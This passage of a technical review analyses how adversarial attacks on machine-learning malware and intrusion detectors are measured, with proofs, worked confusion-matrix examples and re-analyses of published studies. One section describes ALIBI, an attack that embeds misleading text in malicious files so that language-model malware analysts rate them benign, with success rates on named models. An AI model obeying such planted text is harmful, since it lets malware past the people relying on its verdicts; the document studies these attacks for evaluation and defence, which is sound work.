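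Some malware deliberately does little when it recognises a sandbox, so *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) tested its alterations on benign programs. This shows whether a type of alteration tends to break programs, but not whether a particular malicious file still works after being altered. *Tarallo* (2025) points out that earlier work did not run the original and altered malware several times, and so could not distinguish damage caused by the alterations from ordinary variation between runs.

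The original files also need to be tested for functionality. In *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), only 90% of the malicious Android apps passed the functionality test before any attack. Counting every app that fails afterwards as broken by the attack would be the same mistake as counting every file that evades detection as a success for the attack.

Weaker checks are common. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) found that most attacks still failed to preserve what the malware did, and that there were few ways to verify whether an attack had preserved it. *MAB-Malware* (2020) reports that most of the alterations in an earlier toolkit, Gym-Malware, broke 63.24% of the files, while its own broke less than 8%.

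*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android apps and found that none of them compared records of what the original and altered apps did while running. Some researchers checked only that the altered app could be rebuilt. Others checked that it installed or opened, which reveals little about malicious code that runs in the background. Scano and colleagues argue that such checks greatly overstate success rates. They are also promoting their own attack, but their criticism of the checks does not depend on how well that attack performs.

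Reporting evasion and functionality separately also leaves out how many files both evade and work. *Evasion Is Not Enough* (Berger, Hajaj and Dvir, 2020) reports an attack that lowered an Android detector's detection rate by 12% and the share of working apps by 72%. Suppose that these are percentage points, and that the detector caught all of 100 working apps before the attack. Afterwards, 12 apps evade and 28 work, but the number that do both could be anything from 0 to 12. If evading and breaking were independent, about three would do both. SPR avoids this uncertainty because it is measured on the evading files themselves.

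### Verdicts with more than two levels

All the rates so far assume that a detector either flags a file or passes it. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, study language models that act as malware analysts and rate each file malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign. Their attack places misleading text inside a malicious file. They define two success rates, both counted over files that the model rated malicious before the attack:

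- strict ASR = share of those files that the model now rates benign
- soft ASR = share of those files that the model now rates anything other than malicious

They tested three versions of the text on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 35 Windows programs that the model had classified as malicious. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Version | Now benign | Now suspicious or unknown | Strict ASR | Soft ASR |
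|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| B | 18 | 3 | 51.4% | 60.0% |
| C | 29 | 1 | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Version C is the strongest on both measures. B ranks above A on strict ASR because it gets more files rated benign, but A ranks above B on soft ASR because it gets more partial downgrades. Which is stronger depends on how much a partial downgrade is worth to the attacker. If a benign verdict counts as 1 and a partial downgrade as *w*, A scores 14 + 10*w* and B scores 18 + 3*w*, so A is ahead when *w* is above 4/7 (about 0.57). In an organisation that blocks suspicious files, *w* is close to 0 and strict ASR is the better measure. If analysts are so busy that they look only at files rated malicious, *w* is close to 1 and soft ASR is better. A and B differ by only four of the 35 files on strict ASR and three on soft ASR, so neither ranking is reliable.

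The choice also affects how models compare. With the full version of the attack, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both had a strict ASR of zero on the Windows programs, so they look equally resistant by that measure, but their soft ASRs were 71.4% and 42.9%, respectively.

However, Choi and colleagues counted both rates over the 35 programs that Gemini had rated malicious, not over those that each model had itself rated malicious. If GPT-5.5 Pro rated one of the 35 suspicious both before and after the attack, the program still counts as a soft success. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine programs suspicious both times, but the study does not make clear how many of them are among the 35. The 71.4% may therefore include misses from before the attack, like those that inflated the rates on APDS.

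A detector can also have a second check in addition to its classifier. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, a separate program sends the *k* files that look least like the training data to a human analyst. An attack succeeds overall only if the classifier labels the file benign and the file is not among those *k*. A larger *k* makes success harder, so the overall success rate means little unless *k* is also reported.

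The detector in *Learning to Look Benign* has several benign categories, and the attacker aims for a particular one. The study reports the share of all malware classified in any benign category, the share of all malware classified in the intended category, and the share of evading files classified in the intended category. The second rate is the product of the other two. If 10 of 1,000 malicious files evade detection and all 10 are classified in the intended category, the third rate is 100%, but the first two are only 1%.

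## When recall, precision and F1 must agree

If one paper ranks a set of attacks by F1 and another ranks them by recall, the two rankings must be identical as long as every attack faces the same detector on the same files and alters only malware. Rankings by accuracy must also match, and so must rankings by precision, with one exception. They agree because only one of the four confusion-matrix counts can change independently.

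### The proof

Let P be the number of malicious files in the test set. An attack that alters only malware does not affect the detector's verdicts on benign files, so FP and TN stay constant. The detector misses whatever malware it does not catch, so FN = P − TP. Substituting this into the usual formulas leaves TP as the only variable:

- recall = TP / P
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + P)

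Recall clearly rises with TP, because TP appears only in the numerator, and accuracy rises with recall, as the formula for the accuracy drop showed. In the other two formulas it appears in the denominator as well, so it helps to rewrite them:

- precision = 1 − FP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 − 2(FP + P) / (TP + FP + P)

A larger TP makes the fraction after each minus sign smaller, so precision and F1 rise too. If the detector has no false positives, however, precision stays at 1 as long as the detector catches any malware.

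If attack X leaves the detector with fewer true positives than attack Y, X produces lower accuracy, recall, precision and F1. If both leave the same number, they tie on all four. As with accuracy, ranking by the drops gives the same order as ranking by the scores.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) defines a more general property called monotonicity. A measure is monotonic if a correct verdict never lowers the score and a wrong verdict never raises it. A successful evasion replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one, so it can never raise a monotonic measure. Opitz shows that accuracy, macro recall, macro precision and macro F1 are all monotonic. The macro measures are averages of the scores for each class.

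Weighted F1, which weights each class's F1 by class size, does not have the property. Adding a correctly classified file also increases the weight of that file's class, which can lower weighted F1 if the detector performs poorly on that class. But class sizes are constant in the proof above, so the weights don't change, and weighted F1 falls along with the other measures.

### The conditions

The proof depends on these conditions:

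1. Every attack faces the same detector at the same threshold.
2. The test set is the same for every attack, and altered files replace their originals.
3. The attacker alters only malware. (The next section covers attacks that also affect benign files.)
4. The scores come from one detector, or from the combined counts of several, and are not averages of separate scores.
5. For precision, the detector flags at least one benign file. Otherwise precision cannot separate the attacks.

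If these measures rank two attacks in opposite orders, at least one of the first four conditions does not hold. Giving one attack a larger budget does not violate any of these conditions, so the measures still agree, but their ranking may be unfair.

Attack success rate (ASR) is guaranteed to agree with these metrics only if malware the detector missed before the attack also stays missed. Suppose that attack X gets 200 of the example detector's 950 caught files past it and changes nothing else, leaving 750 true positives. Attack Y gets 210 past it, but also causes the detector to catch 30 of the 50 files it used to miss, leaving 770. Y has the higher ASR, 22.1% against 21.1%, but X lowers recall further, to 0.75 against 0.77.

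The first condition also means that the result holds when comparing attacks on one detector, but not when comparing detectors under one attack. Suppose that under the same attack, one detector catches 500 of 1,000 malicious files and flags 50 benign ones, while another catches 520 and flags 300. The second has higher recall but a lower F1, 0.571 against 0.645.

The second condition is easy to break without noticing. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested fifteen detectors that look for attacks in network traffic records. Eight evasion methods altered the malicious records, and mean recall fell from 0.87 to 0.67.

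Alatawi altered only malicious records, and the results are consistent with this. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of normal records that the detector labels as normal. Mean balanced accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.79, half as much as recall, as expected if the detector's decisions on normal records did not change.

Alatawi added 205,224 altered records to the test set and kept the 230,879 original malicious records, which raised the share of malicious records from about 18% to 30%. For a linear detector trained by stochastic gradient descent, recall fell from 0.82 to 0.73, while macro F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.77.

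The reported scores imply that the detector caught roughly 189,000 malicious records before the attack and 318,000 afterwards, because there were more of them to catch. It flagged roughly 166,000 normal records both times, so its precision on malicious records rose from about 0.53 to 0.66, which more than made up for the lower recall. If altered records had replaced all the originals and the detector had caught them at the same rate, macro F1 would have fallen to about 0.70.

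Including the original records also makes the fall in mean recall look smaller. If the detectors still caught 87% of the original records, they must have caught only about 44% of the altered ones to reach an overall recall of 0.67. This agrees with the mean success rate of 0.56 in the body of Alatawi's paper. The abstract gives 0.41, which would have left mean recall at about 0.74.

The precision column in Alatawi's results gives precision for the normal class, TN / (TN + FN), which is the share of passed records that are normal. Its mean fell from 0.97 to 0.86, but alarms from at least the linear detector became more reliable. A reader who mistook the column for the usual precision would think that the detectors' alarms had become less reliable.

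Alatawi also combines balanced accuracy, macro F1 and one minus the attack success rate, equally weighted, into a "Robustness Index". Under the conditions above, and if records missed before the attack are still missed after it, all three parts rise with TP. The index would then rank attacks on a single detector in the same order as recall.

### The same order, but different drops

The measures rank attacks in the same order, but their estimates of an attack's damage can differ widely. The table shows the example detector's scores as it catches less and less malware.

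| Malware caught, out of 1,000 | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 (no attack) | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 750 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.850 | 0.938 |
| 475 | 0.475 | 0.623 | 0.713 | 0.905 |
| 95 | 0.095 | 0.166 | 0.523 | 0.655 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.480 | 0.167 |

When an attack gets half of the previously detected malware past the detector, recall falls by 47.5 points, F1 by about 33, accuracy by about 24, and precision by less than 5. A paper that reported only precision would make the attack look almost harmless.

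Each evasion barely lowers precision while nearly all flagged files are malware, but lowers it much more once few true positives remain. One more evasion lowers precision about a hundred times as much when the detector catches 50 malicious files as when it catches 950.

The fewer false positives a detector has, the longer its precision stays high as malware evades it. If the example detector flagged only one benign file, its precision would still be 0.998 after half of the caught malware had evaded it. A test set containing only malware produces no false positives, so precision is 1 unless the detector catches nothing, in which case it is undefined (0/0). Rounding can also hide the agreement between the measures. With 50 false positives, attacks that leave 750 and 740 files caught both give a precision of 0.94 to two decimal places, although their recall differs by one percentage point.

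Relative drops follow a fixed order. If TP′ is the number of true positives after the attack, dividing each score after the attack by the score before it gives:

- recall: TP′/TP
- F1: TP′/TP × (TP + FP + P) / (TP′ + FP + P)
- precision: TP′/TP × (TP + FP) / (TP′ + FP)

The second factor is above 1 for both F1 and precision, so both keep a larger share of their original value than recall does. The factor is larger for precision, because adding P to the top and bottom of a fraction above 1 brings it closer to 1. Recall therefore always has the largest relative drop, followed by F1 and then precision. When missed files stay missed, the relative drop in recall equals ASR, so the relative drop in F1 understates ASR unless every file evades.

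This affects how to read *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026), which tested two forms of logistic regression and a combination of them on about 100,000 Android apps. The paper reports that PGD caused an F1 "collapse" of 68–84% when it could change each feature by up to 0.10, and that recall fell the most.

If these are relative drops and the attack altered only malware, the formulas above require recall to fall more than F1 or precision, so that finding is not evidence of anything particular to PGD or the detectors. On the example detector, F1 losses of 68% and 84% would correspond to attack success rates of about 80% and 91%.

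Irawan and Atmajaya do not specify in the abstract whether they also altered benign apps. Doing so could have added false positives and made precision fall further than recall. Recall fell further instead, which is consistent with an attack on malware alone but does not prove it.

They also found that PGD consistently beat FGSM. If both attacks altered only malware, recall and accuracy would rank the attacks in the same order for each detector. They report that one form of logistic regression kept an F1 4–9% higher than the other under moderate attacks, but other metrics might not give the same order because this compares two detectors. The one with the higher F1 may have caught more malware or just raised fewer false alarms.

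The drops differ so much in size that confusing two measures can badly distort how strong an attack appears. *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, the 2020 study that focuses on precision, is an example. Its detectors use counts of events inside the processor, such as incorrect predictions of which instruction comes next. The researchers replicated an earlier attack on 50 malicious programs and tested these alongside 50 unaltered benign programs. They report that "precision" fell from 75.65% to 53.96% for a decision tree and from 72.43% to 50.96% for a neural network.

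The paper reverses the usual definitions of false positive and false negative, counting malware labelled benign as a false positive and a benign program labelled malware as a false negative. Its formula for precision therefore gives recall, and vice versa. Two other details support this reading. The paper treats precision and accuracy as equivalent on test sets containing only malware, which is true of recall, whereas precision as usually defined would be 1. The neural network's scores before the attack also fit the swapped definitions better, since with classes of equal size they imply an accuracy of 76.3%, close to the reported 76.35%, while the usual definitions imply 74.3%.

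The table compares the two readings. The second treats the figures as real precision and assumes the number of false positives did not change.

| | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Recall after the attack, if "precision" means recall | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| ASR on that reading | 29% | 30% |
| Recall after the attack, if "precision" means precision | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| ASR on that reading | 62% | 60% |

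The usual definition makes the attack look about twice as successful as it was. Even the 29% and 30% are slightly too high, because the scores from before the attack were not measured on the same 50 malicious programs. On the original versions of those programs, the detectors scored 74.2% and 72.1%, which gives success rates of about 27% and 29%.

### How averaging over detectors reverses the order

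Researchers often test an attack on several detectors and report the average score. The averages for recall, precision and F1 can disagree even if every individual test meets the conditions. For example, two detectors might each be tested on 1,000 malicious files and each have 50 false positives. One attack affects both detectors equally, while another hardly affects the first but nearly defeats the second.

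| Attack | Caught by detector 1 | Caught by detector 2 | Mean recall | Mean precision | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 500 | 500 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.645 |
| Uneven | 950 | 100 | 0.525 | 0.808 | 0.562 |

The even attack is stronger by mean recall, but the uneven attack is stronger by mean precision and mean F1. The three measures still agree on each detector separately, with the even attack stronger against detector 1 and the uneven attack stronger against detector 2.

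The averages rank the attacks differently because each file that evades lowers recall by the same amount, but lowers F1 and precision by more when fewer true positives remain. The even attack gets 450 more files past detector 1 than the uneven one, which lowers F1 there by an extra 30 points. The uneven attack gets only 400 more past detector 2, but this lowers F1 there by an extra 47 points. The uneven attack therefore lowers mean F1 more, even though it gets fewer files through in total.

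The gap in recall can be much larger without changing this result. If detector 2 still caught 215 files under the uneven attack, mean recall would be about 0.58, compared with 0.50 under the even attack, but the uneven attack would still have the lower mean F1. Such a reversal is possible only when each attack is stronger against a different detector. If one attack leaves fewer true positives on every detector, it also has the lower mean on every measure.

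Recall, precision and F1 agree again if the two detectors' counts are added up before the scores are calculated. Across both detectors, the even attack leaves 1,000 true positives and the uneven attack leaves 1,050, with 100 false positives each. The even attack gives lower recall (0.500 against 0.525), precision (0.909 against 0.913) and F1 (0.645 against 0.667). This is because the proof applies to combined counts as well as to a single detector's counts.

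Combined counts are useful to an attacker whose files are equally likely to be scanned by either detector, but less useful to one who knows which detector a target runs. That attacker would choose the uneven attack against detector 2 and the even attack against detector 1, so the separate scores matter more than any average.

"Mean F1" can refer to two calculations. One averages the F1 scores, and the other averages precision and recall first, then calculates F1 from those averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the second result is never lower than the first, can exceed it by as much as 0.5, and can rank classifiers differently. The paper averages over classes, but the same problem arises when averaging over detectors. If detector 2 still caught 120 files under the uneven attack instead of 100, the average of the F1 scores would be 0.578, and the F1 of the average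 precision and recall would be 0.650. Both calculations give 0.645 for the even attack, so the uneven attack is stronger by the first calculation and weaker by the second. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores and say researchers should at least state which formula they used.

Averaging over malware families can reverse a ranking of attacks even if recall is the only measure. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with three classes in which a classifier is right on 80 of 100 cases. Recall is 80% if every case counts equally but 74.4% if every class counts equally, because the classifier finds only half of the cases in one class.

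Suppose a test set contains 900 files from one malware family and 100 from another, and the detector initially catches all of them. One attack gets half of the large family past the detector and none of the small one, so recall is 0.55 over all files and 0.75 as an average over families. Another attack gets all of the small family past the detector and none of the large one, so recall is 0.90 over all files and 0.50 as an average over families. The first attack is therefore stronger if every file counts equally, but weaker if every family does.

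The name "micro F1" can also be confusing because it usually means an F1 calculated from combined counts. If those counts cover both the malicious and benign classes, micro F1 equals accuracy, as Opitz proves. In the two-detector example, the combined counts cover only the malicious class, so the resulting F1 differs from accuracy.

Reporting how much an attack's results vary between detectors makes it easier to see when the attack works better on some than on others. For each attack, Alatawi gives the mean, median, standard deviation and range of the success rate. Three gradient methods, PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, had median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88 across the detectors. HopSkipJump, which uses only the detector's verdicts, had a mean success rate of 0.53, but its success varied more between detectors, so the mean is a poor guide to how it would do against any particular one.

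## How attacks that also affect benign files reverse the ranking

Accuracy, recall, precision and F1 rank attacks identically as long as the detector's verdicts on benign files stay the same. If an attack changes those verdicts too, the numbers of true and false positives both change, which affects each measure differently. The attack that lowers recall the most can then be the one that lowers precision the least.

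### How benign files come to be altered

Some researchers alter benign files because they run a general-purpose attack, such as FGSM or PGD, on the whole test set. The attack pushes every file towards the wrong label, so malware looks more benign and benign files look more like malware. *A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System* (2023) used FGSM, PGD, JSMA and a fourth attack on a network intrusion detector. The detector mistook normal traffic for anomalies and anomalies for normal traffic.

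In other cases the attacker wants false alarms. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) separates integrity attacks from availability attacks. An integrity attack gets malicious samples past the classifier, giving the attacker access to whatever the classifier protects. An availability attack denies access to legitimate users, for example by making the classifier block their files. For a malware detector, an integrity attack therefore increases false negatives, and an availability attack usually increases false positives.

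Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, define an availability attack slightly differently, as one that raises both error rates. They study adversarial benign examples, which are harmless programs altered so that a detector flags them. These programs do no direct damage, but they can make users lose trust in their antivirus product and cause legitimate companies' software to be blocked. Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021), in *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT*, add the danger of alert fatigue. A person who has to check too many alerts pays less attention to each one and may dismiss a real one.

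An outside attacker usually can't alter the benign files on other people's computers, but they can write harmless files and send them to the detector. A test that alters every benign file therefore represents a more powerful attacker than most real ones.

Biggio and colleagues recommend stating what share of each class the attacker controls. In their spam-filter example, the attacker alters all of the spam and none of the legitimate email. A general-purpose attack on a whole test set would alter 100% of both classes.

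Many papers leave this share out, which can make their choice of measure hard to judge. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) prefer precision, recall and F1 to accuracy because both false positives and false negatives can have severe consequences. But their attack alters only malicious traffic, and they report its effect as a fall in the detection rate, in one case from 100% to 14%. Recall is enough to rank such attacks on a given detector, because the number of false positives doesn't change.

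### One detector, three attacks, four rankings

Suppose three attacks target the example detector, again tested on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files. Attack A alters only malware. Attacks B and C alter both kinds of file, and C mostly causes false alarms.

| | No attack | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware caught (TP) | 950 | 550 | 700 | 900 |
| Malware missed (FN) | 50 | 450 | 300 | 100 |
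| Benign files flagged (FP) | 50 | 50 | 500 | 670 |
| Accuracy | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.615 |
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.550 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| Precision | 0.950 | 0.917 | 0.583 | 0.573 |
| F1 | 0.950 | 0.688 | 0.636 | 0.700 |

The lower the score, the stronger the attack. From strongest to weakest, the rankings are:

- accuracy: B, C, A
- recall: A, B, C
- precision: C, B, A
- F1: B, A, C

No two measures rank the attacks the same way, and recall and precision rank them in opposite orders. If malware that the detector missed before the attack is still missed afterward, the attack success rate is 42% for A, 26% for B and 5% for C, even though C makes the detector flag two-thirds of benign files.

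The measures can rank two attacks in opposite orders only when one causes more misses and the other causes more false alarms. An attack that causes more of both is stronger on all four measures. Here A causes the most misses and the fewest false alarms, C does the opposite, and B is in between on both. The ranking therefore depends on how many false alarms are considered as bad as one missed malicious file.

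### How many false alarms equal one miss

One false alarm lowers accuracy as much as one miss, because each turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. False alarms don't affect recall, because its formula doesn't include false positives.

For precision and F1, the answer depends on the current score. Let P be the number of malicious files, and rearrange each formula to give the number of false positives at a precision of p or an F1 of F:

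- precision: FP = TP × (1 − p)/p
- F1: FP = TP × (2 − F)/F − P

If the detector misses one more malicious file, TP falls by one. FP would then have to fall by (1 − p)/p to keep precision at p, so one miss lowers precision as much as (1 − p)/p false alarms. By the same reasoning, one miss lowers F1 as much as (2 − F)/F false alarms.

| False alarms equal to one miss | No attack | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
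| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| F1 | 1.11 | 1.91 | 2.14 | 1.86 |

One more miss under attack A would lower F1 from 0.6875 to 0.6867. Two more false alarms would lower it by almost the same amount, which fits the rate of 1.91 false alarms per miss.

These rates explain all four rankings. A causes 150 more misses than B, while B causes 450 more false alarms than A, which is three for each extra miss. A therefore ranks as the stronger attack only under a measure that gives one miss more weight than three false alarms, and recall is the only one of the four that does.

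The same calculation works for the other pairs:

- **B and C:** B causes 200 more misses and C causes 170 more false alarms, or 0.85 per miss. Precision has a rate below 0.85 at both attacks, so it puts C ahead. The other measures put B ahead.
- **A and C:** A causes 350 more misses and C causes 620 more false alarms, or about 1.77 per miss. The rate for F1 is above this, at 1.91 for A and 1.86 for C, so F1 narrowly puts A ahead. Recall agrees, while accuracy and precision put C ahead.

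The rate can be calculated from either attack. For a fixed score, each formula above gives a straight line on a graph of FP against TP, so the line through one attack's point shows exactly whether the other attack scores higher or lower.

Precision and F1 can behave very differently from how they do in this example. A false alarm lowers precision more than a miss does only when precision is above 0.5. At a precision of 0.95, one false alarm lowers it as much as 19 misses. At 0.5 the two errors have equal effect, and at 0.1 one miss lowers precision as much as nine false alarms. One miss always lowers F1 at least as much as one false alarm does. It lowers F1 as much as three false alarms at an F1 of 0.5, and as much as 19 at an F1 of 0.1.

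### Reading the rates as costs

Another way to rank attacks is to put a cost on each kind of error and add up the damage. Suppose that a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm. Measured in false alarms, the total cost of the detector's errors is:

- A: 450*k* + 50
- B: 300*k* + 500
- C: 100*k* + 670

The ranking changes at the three ratios already calculated:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms (*k*) | Strongest to weakest | Measure with this ranking |
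|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85 | C, B, A | Precision |
| 0.85 to 1.77 | B, C, A | Accuracy |
| 1.77 to 3 | B, A, C | F1 |
| Above 3 | A, B, C | Recall |

Each measure gives the same ranking as one range of *k*, so choosing a measure amounts to choosing a range. No value of *k* makes B the weakest attack.

To take some invented figures, suppose that a missed malicious file costs a company $500 on average and a false alarm costs $10 of an analyst's time. Compared with no attack, A adds $200,000 to the company's costs, B adds $129,500 and C adds $31,200. A is the strongest by far, as it is by recall. Now suppose that the company's software deletes every file it flags, and that each wrongly deleted program costs $1,000. A still adds $200,000, but B adds $575,000 and C adds $645,000, so the ranking is the same as by precision. (Where most files are benign, false alarms would make up even more of the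 total.)

One objection is that researchers rarely know how much harm a missed file or a false alarm would cause. A missed file might be ransomware that shuts down a hospital or a program that shows unwanted adverts. A false alarm might affect an obscure tool or a part of the operating system. The harm also differs between organisations, so if a paper invented a single figure, its ranking could look more precise than it is.

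But standard measures have the same problem, because each one implies a cost ratio. Ranking these three attacks by F1 means assuming that a miss costs about twice as much as a false alarm. That ratio also changes with the detector's performance, which is hard to justify, because a company doesn't lose more money from one infection when its detector's F1 falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

A reader can often rank the attacks without knowing exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Anyone confident that the number is above three knows that A is the strongest attack, whether the number is 5 or 500. Researchers could therefore report the number at which two attacks change places, or just the true and false positives from which readers can calculate it.

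Biggio and colleagues write that in spam filtering, marking a legitimate email as spam is much more harmful than letting a spam message through. F1 can't represent this, because a missed spam message always lowers it at least as much as a wrongly flagged email does. The researchers instead compare filters by how much spam each one catches while flagging no more than 10% of legitimate email. F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight, is even less suitable for spam. On the three attacks here, it gives the same ranking as recall.

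Adding up the harm from each error also assumes that the hundredth false alarm does as much harm as the first. This is doubtful when an attack makes a detector flag half of all benign files, because users would probably switch the detector off, and it would then catch no malware. The attacker in Podschwadt and Takabi's false-alarm scenario is counting on users to do this.

A limit on analysts' time can have a similar effect, which is a good argument for measuring precision. Suppose that analysts can check only 600 of the detector's alerts, chosen at random. Under attack A, there are 600 alerts, so the analysts find all 550 malicious files among them. Under attack B, there are 1,200 alerts, so they find about 350 of the 700 malicious files flagged. Under attack C, there are 1,570 alerts, so they find about 344 of 900. The number of malicious files they find is 600 times the precision, so C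 is the most damaging attack, even though the detector misses the least malware under it. If the analysts could check every alert, A would be the most damaging because they would find only 550 malicious files.

### What published results show

Salman and colleagues rewrote the code of both malicious and benign programs, using versions of one technique aimed at three detectors: MalConv, a random forest, and ssdeep, which compares a file's fingerprint with stored ones. They report the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

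Salman and colleagues' attack on MalConv altered benign programs as well as malware, and the benign programs accounted for almost exactly half of the drop in accuracy. On 2,765 malicious and 1,564 benign programs, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 31.0%, with 1,158 fewer true positives and 1,151 more false positives. If the attack had altered only the malware, accuracy would have fallen to about 57.6%. A reader who attributed the whole 53-point drop to evasion would greatly overestimate how much malware got through.

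Salman and colleagues could not process every program for every target, so their main results for the three attacks come from different sets of files. They also tested all three attacks on the same 606 malicious and 101 benign programs, using the detectors separately and in combination. The table shows the results for the combination that flags a program when at least two of the three detectors do. The scores are calculated from the published counts because some of the F1 values printed for the separate detectors are weighted averages over both classes.

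| Attack aimed at | TP | FP | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 572 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.944 | 0.998 | 0.970 |
| MalConv | 463 | 64 | 0.707 | 0.764 | 0.879 | 0.817 |
| Random forest | 574 | 21 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| ssdeep | 329 | 43 | 0.547 | 0.543 | 0.884 | 0.673 |

The attack on ssdeep is the strongest by accuracy, recall and F1, while the attack on MalConv is the strongest by precision. The ssdeep attack causes 134 more misses and the MalConv attack causes 21 more false alarms. The MalConv attack is more damaging only if one false alarm does more harm than about 6.4 misses. The gap in precision is also so small that four fewer false alarms under the MalConv attack would have reversed it.

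The ssdeep row has a more serious problem. Salman and colleagues also tried flagging a program when any one detector flagged it, or only when all three did. The true positives under the three rules should add up to the total for the separate detectors, because a program that two detectors flag, for example, counts under two of the rules. The totals match exactly for the original programs and for the attacks on MalConv and the random forest. But for the attack on ssdeep, the rules give 1,224 true positives and the separate detectors give only 927. The false positives don't match either, at 91 and 146. Perhaps the researchers used a different ssdeep threshold in the two tests. Until somebody explains the mismatch, this reversal is poor evidence.

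The false positives of ssdeep are odd in another way. When tested separately after the attack aimed at it, ssdeep missed 543 of the 606 malicious programs and flagged all 101 benign ones. A program that matches no stored fingerprint should get the same verdict whether it is malicious or benign. The researchers seem to have counted any failed match as an error, so these false positives may not be alarms that a user would see.

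MalConv's separate results avoid both problems, and they contain a small reversal between the two attacks aimed at other detectors:

| Attack on MalConv | TP | FP | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 459 | 4 | 0.786 | 0.757 | 0.991 | 0.859 |
| Aimed at ssdeep | 462 | 5 | 0.789 | 0.762 | 0.989 | 0.861 |
| Aimed at the random forest | 541 | 10 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.982 | 0.935 |

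The attack aimed at ssdeep is stronger by accuracy, recall and F1, while the one aimed at the random forest is stronger by precision. Whether the attacks worked at all also depends on the measure. Both attacks raised MalConv's accuracy, recall and F1, and slightly lowered its precision. But the drop in precision comes from only a few false alarms, and an attacker would not choose either attack against MalConv.

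False alarms are much more numerous in Kozák and Jureček's comparison. They ran each of six attacks on MalConv twice, once to make malware look benign and once to make benign programs look malicious. They give an evasion rate for each run, which for benign programs is the share that MalConv wrongly flags. The last three columns are calculated for a hypothetical test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, all of which MalConv classified correctly before the attack.

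| Attack | Malware missed | Benign files flagged | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartialDOS | 93.1% | 71.9% | 0.175 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| MAB-Malware | 91.0% | 65.0% | 0.220 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| FullDOS | 56.0% | 97.6% | 0.232 | 0.311 | 0.364 |
| ExtendDOS | 43.5% | 96.8% | 0.298 | 0.368 | 0.446 |
| FGSM | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.634 | 0.651 | 0.613 |
| GAMMA | 36.3% | 16.3% | 0.737 | 0.796 | 0.708 |

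FullDOS and ExtendDOS cause the most false alarms, but PartialDOS and MAB-Malware get the most malware past the detectors. Accuracy, recall, precision and F1 still all give the ranking in the table, and only the false positive rate puts FullDOS first.

Precision is an unreliable guide to which attack causes the most false alarms, because it is so low here that a miss lowers it more than a false alarm does. At PartialDOS's precision of 0.088, one miss lowers it as much as about ten false alarms. The false positive rate is a better measure for someone worried about blocked legitimate software.

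The calculation is approximate because the sets of files differed between attacks. For example, the malware rate comes from 2,035 files for FullDOS and 5,397 for MAB-Malware. Kozák and Jureček discarded files that an attack had left unchanged, most often because the detector had already misclassified them, so the assumption about MalConv's earlier verdicts is reasonable.

Research on network intrusion detectors contains a reversal that looks much larger. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a neural network to tell attack traffic from normal traffic, then altered the test records with two versions of FGSM. They report these scores at the largest attack budget:

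| Version of FGSM | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.927 | 0.895 | 0.563 | 0.690 |
| Non-targeted | 0.768 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.769 |

The non-targeted version of the attack lowers accuracy and precision more, while the targeted version lowers recall and F1 more. The researchers warn that an organisation satisfied with accuracy above 90% would overlook the fall in recall.

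However, these scores can't all come from a single confusion matrix with attack traffic as the positive class. Only 107 of the 733,705 test records are normal traffic, so accuracy and recall could differ by at most about 0.015 percentage points, but in the table they differ by 36 points for the targeted version. Precision would also have to be above 0.999, since there could be at most 107 false positives. The software may have scored the network's two outputs separately, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

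*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports two neural networks whose order under the same attack depends on whether they are compared by accuracy or F1. At the largest FGSM budget, one had 49.5% accuracy and 48.7% F1, and the other had 51.3% accuracy and 48.1% F1. This compares detectors, so it doesn't show that the two measures rank attacks differently.

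The published reversals between attacks are therefore either very small or based on inconsistent figures. Only arithmetic supports the possibility of a large reversal like the one between A, B and C.

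## How the detection threshold and the share of malware change the ranking

When attacks alter only malware, accuracy, recall, precision and F1 all rank the attacks in the same order at a given detection threshold. Changing the threshold can reverse that order on all four measures.

### Two attacks that swap places
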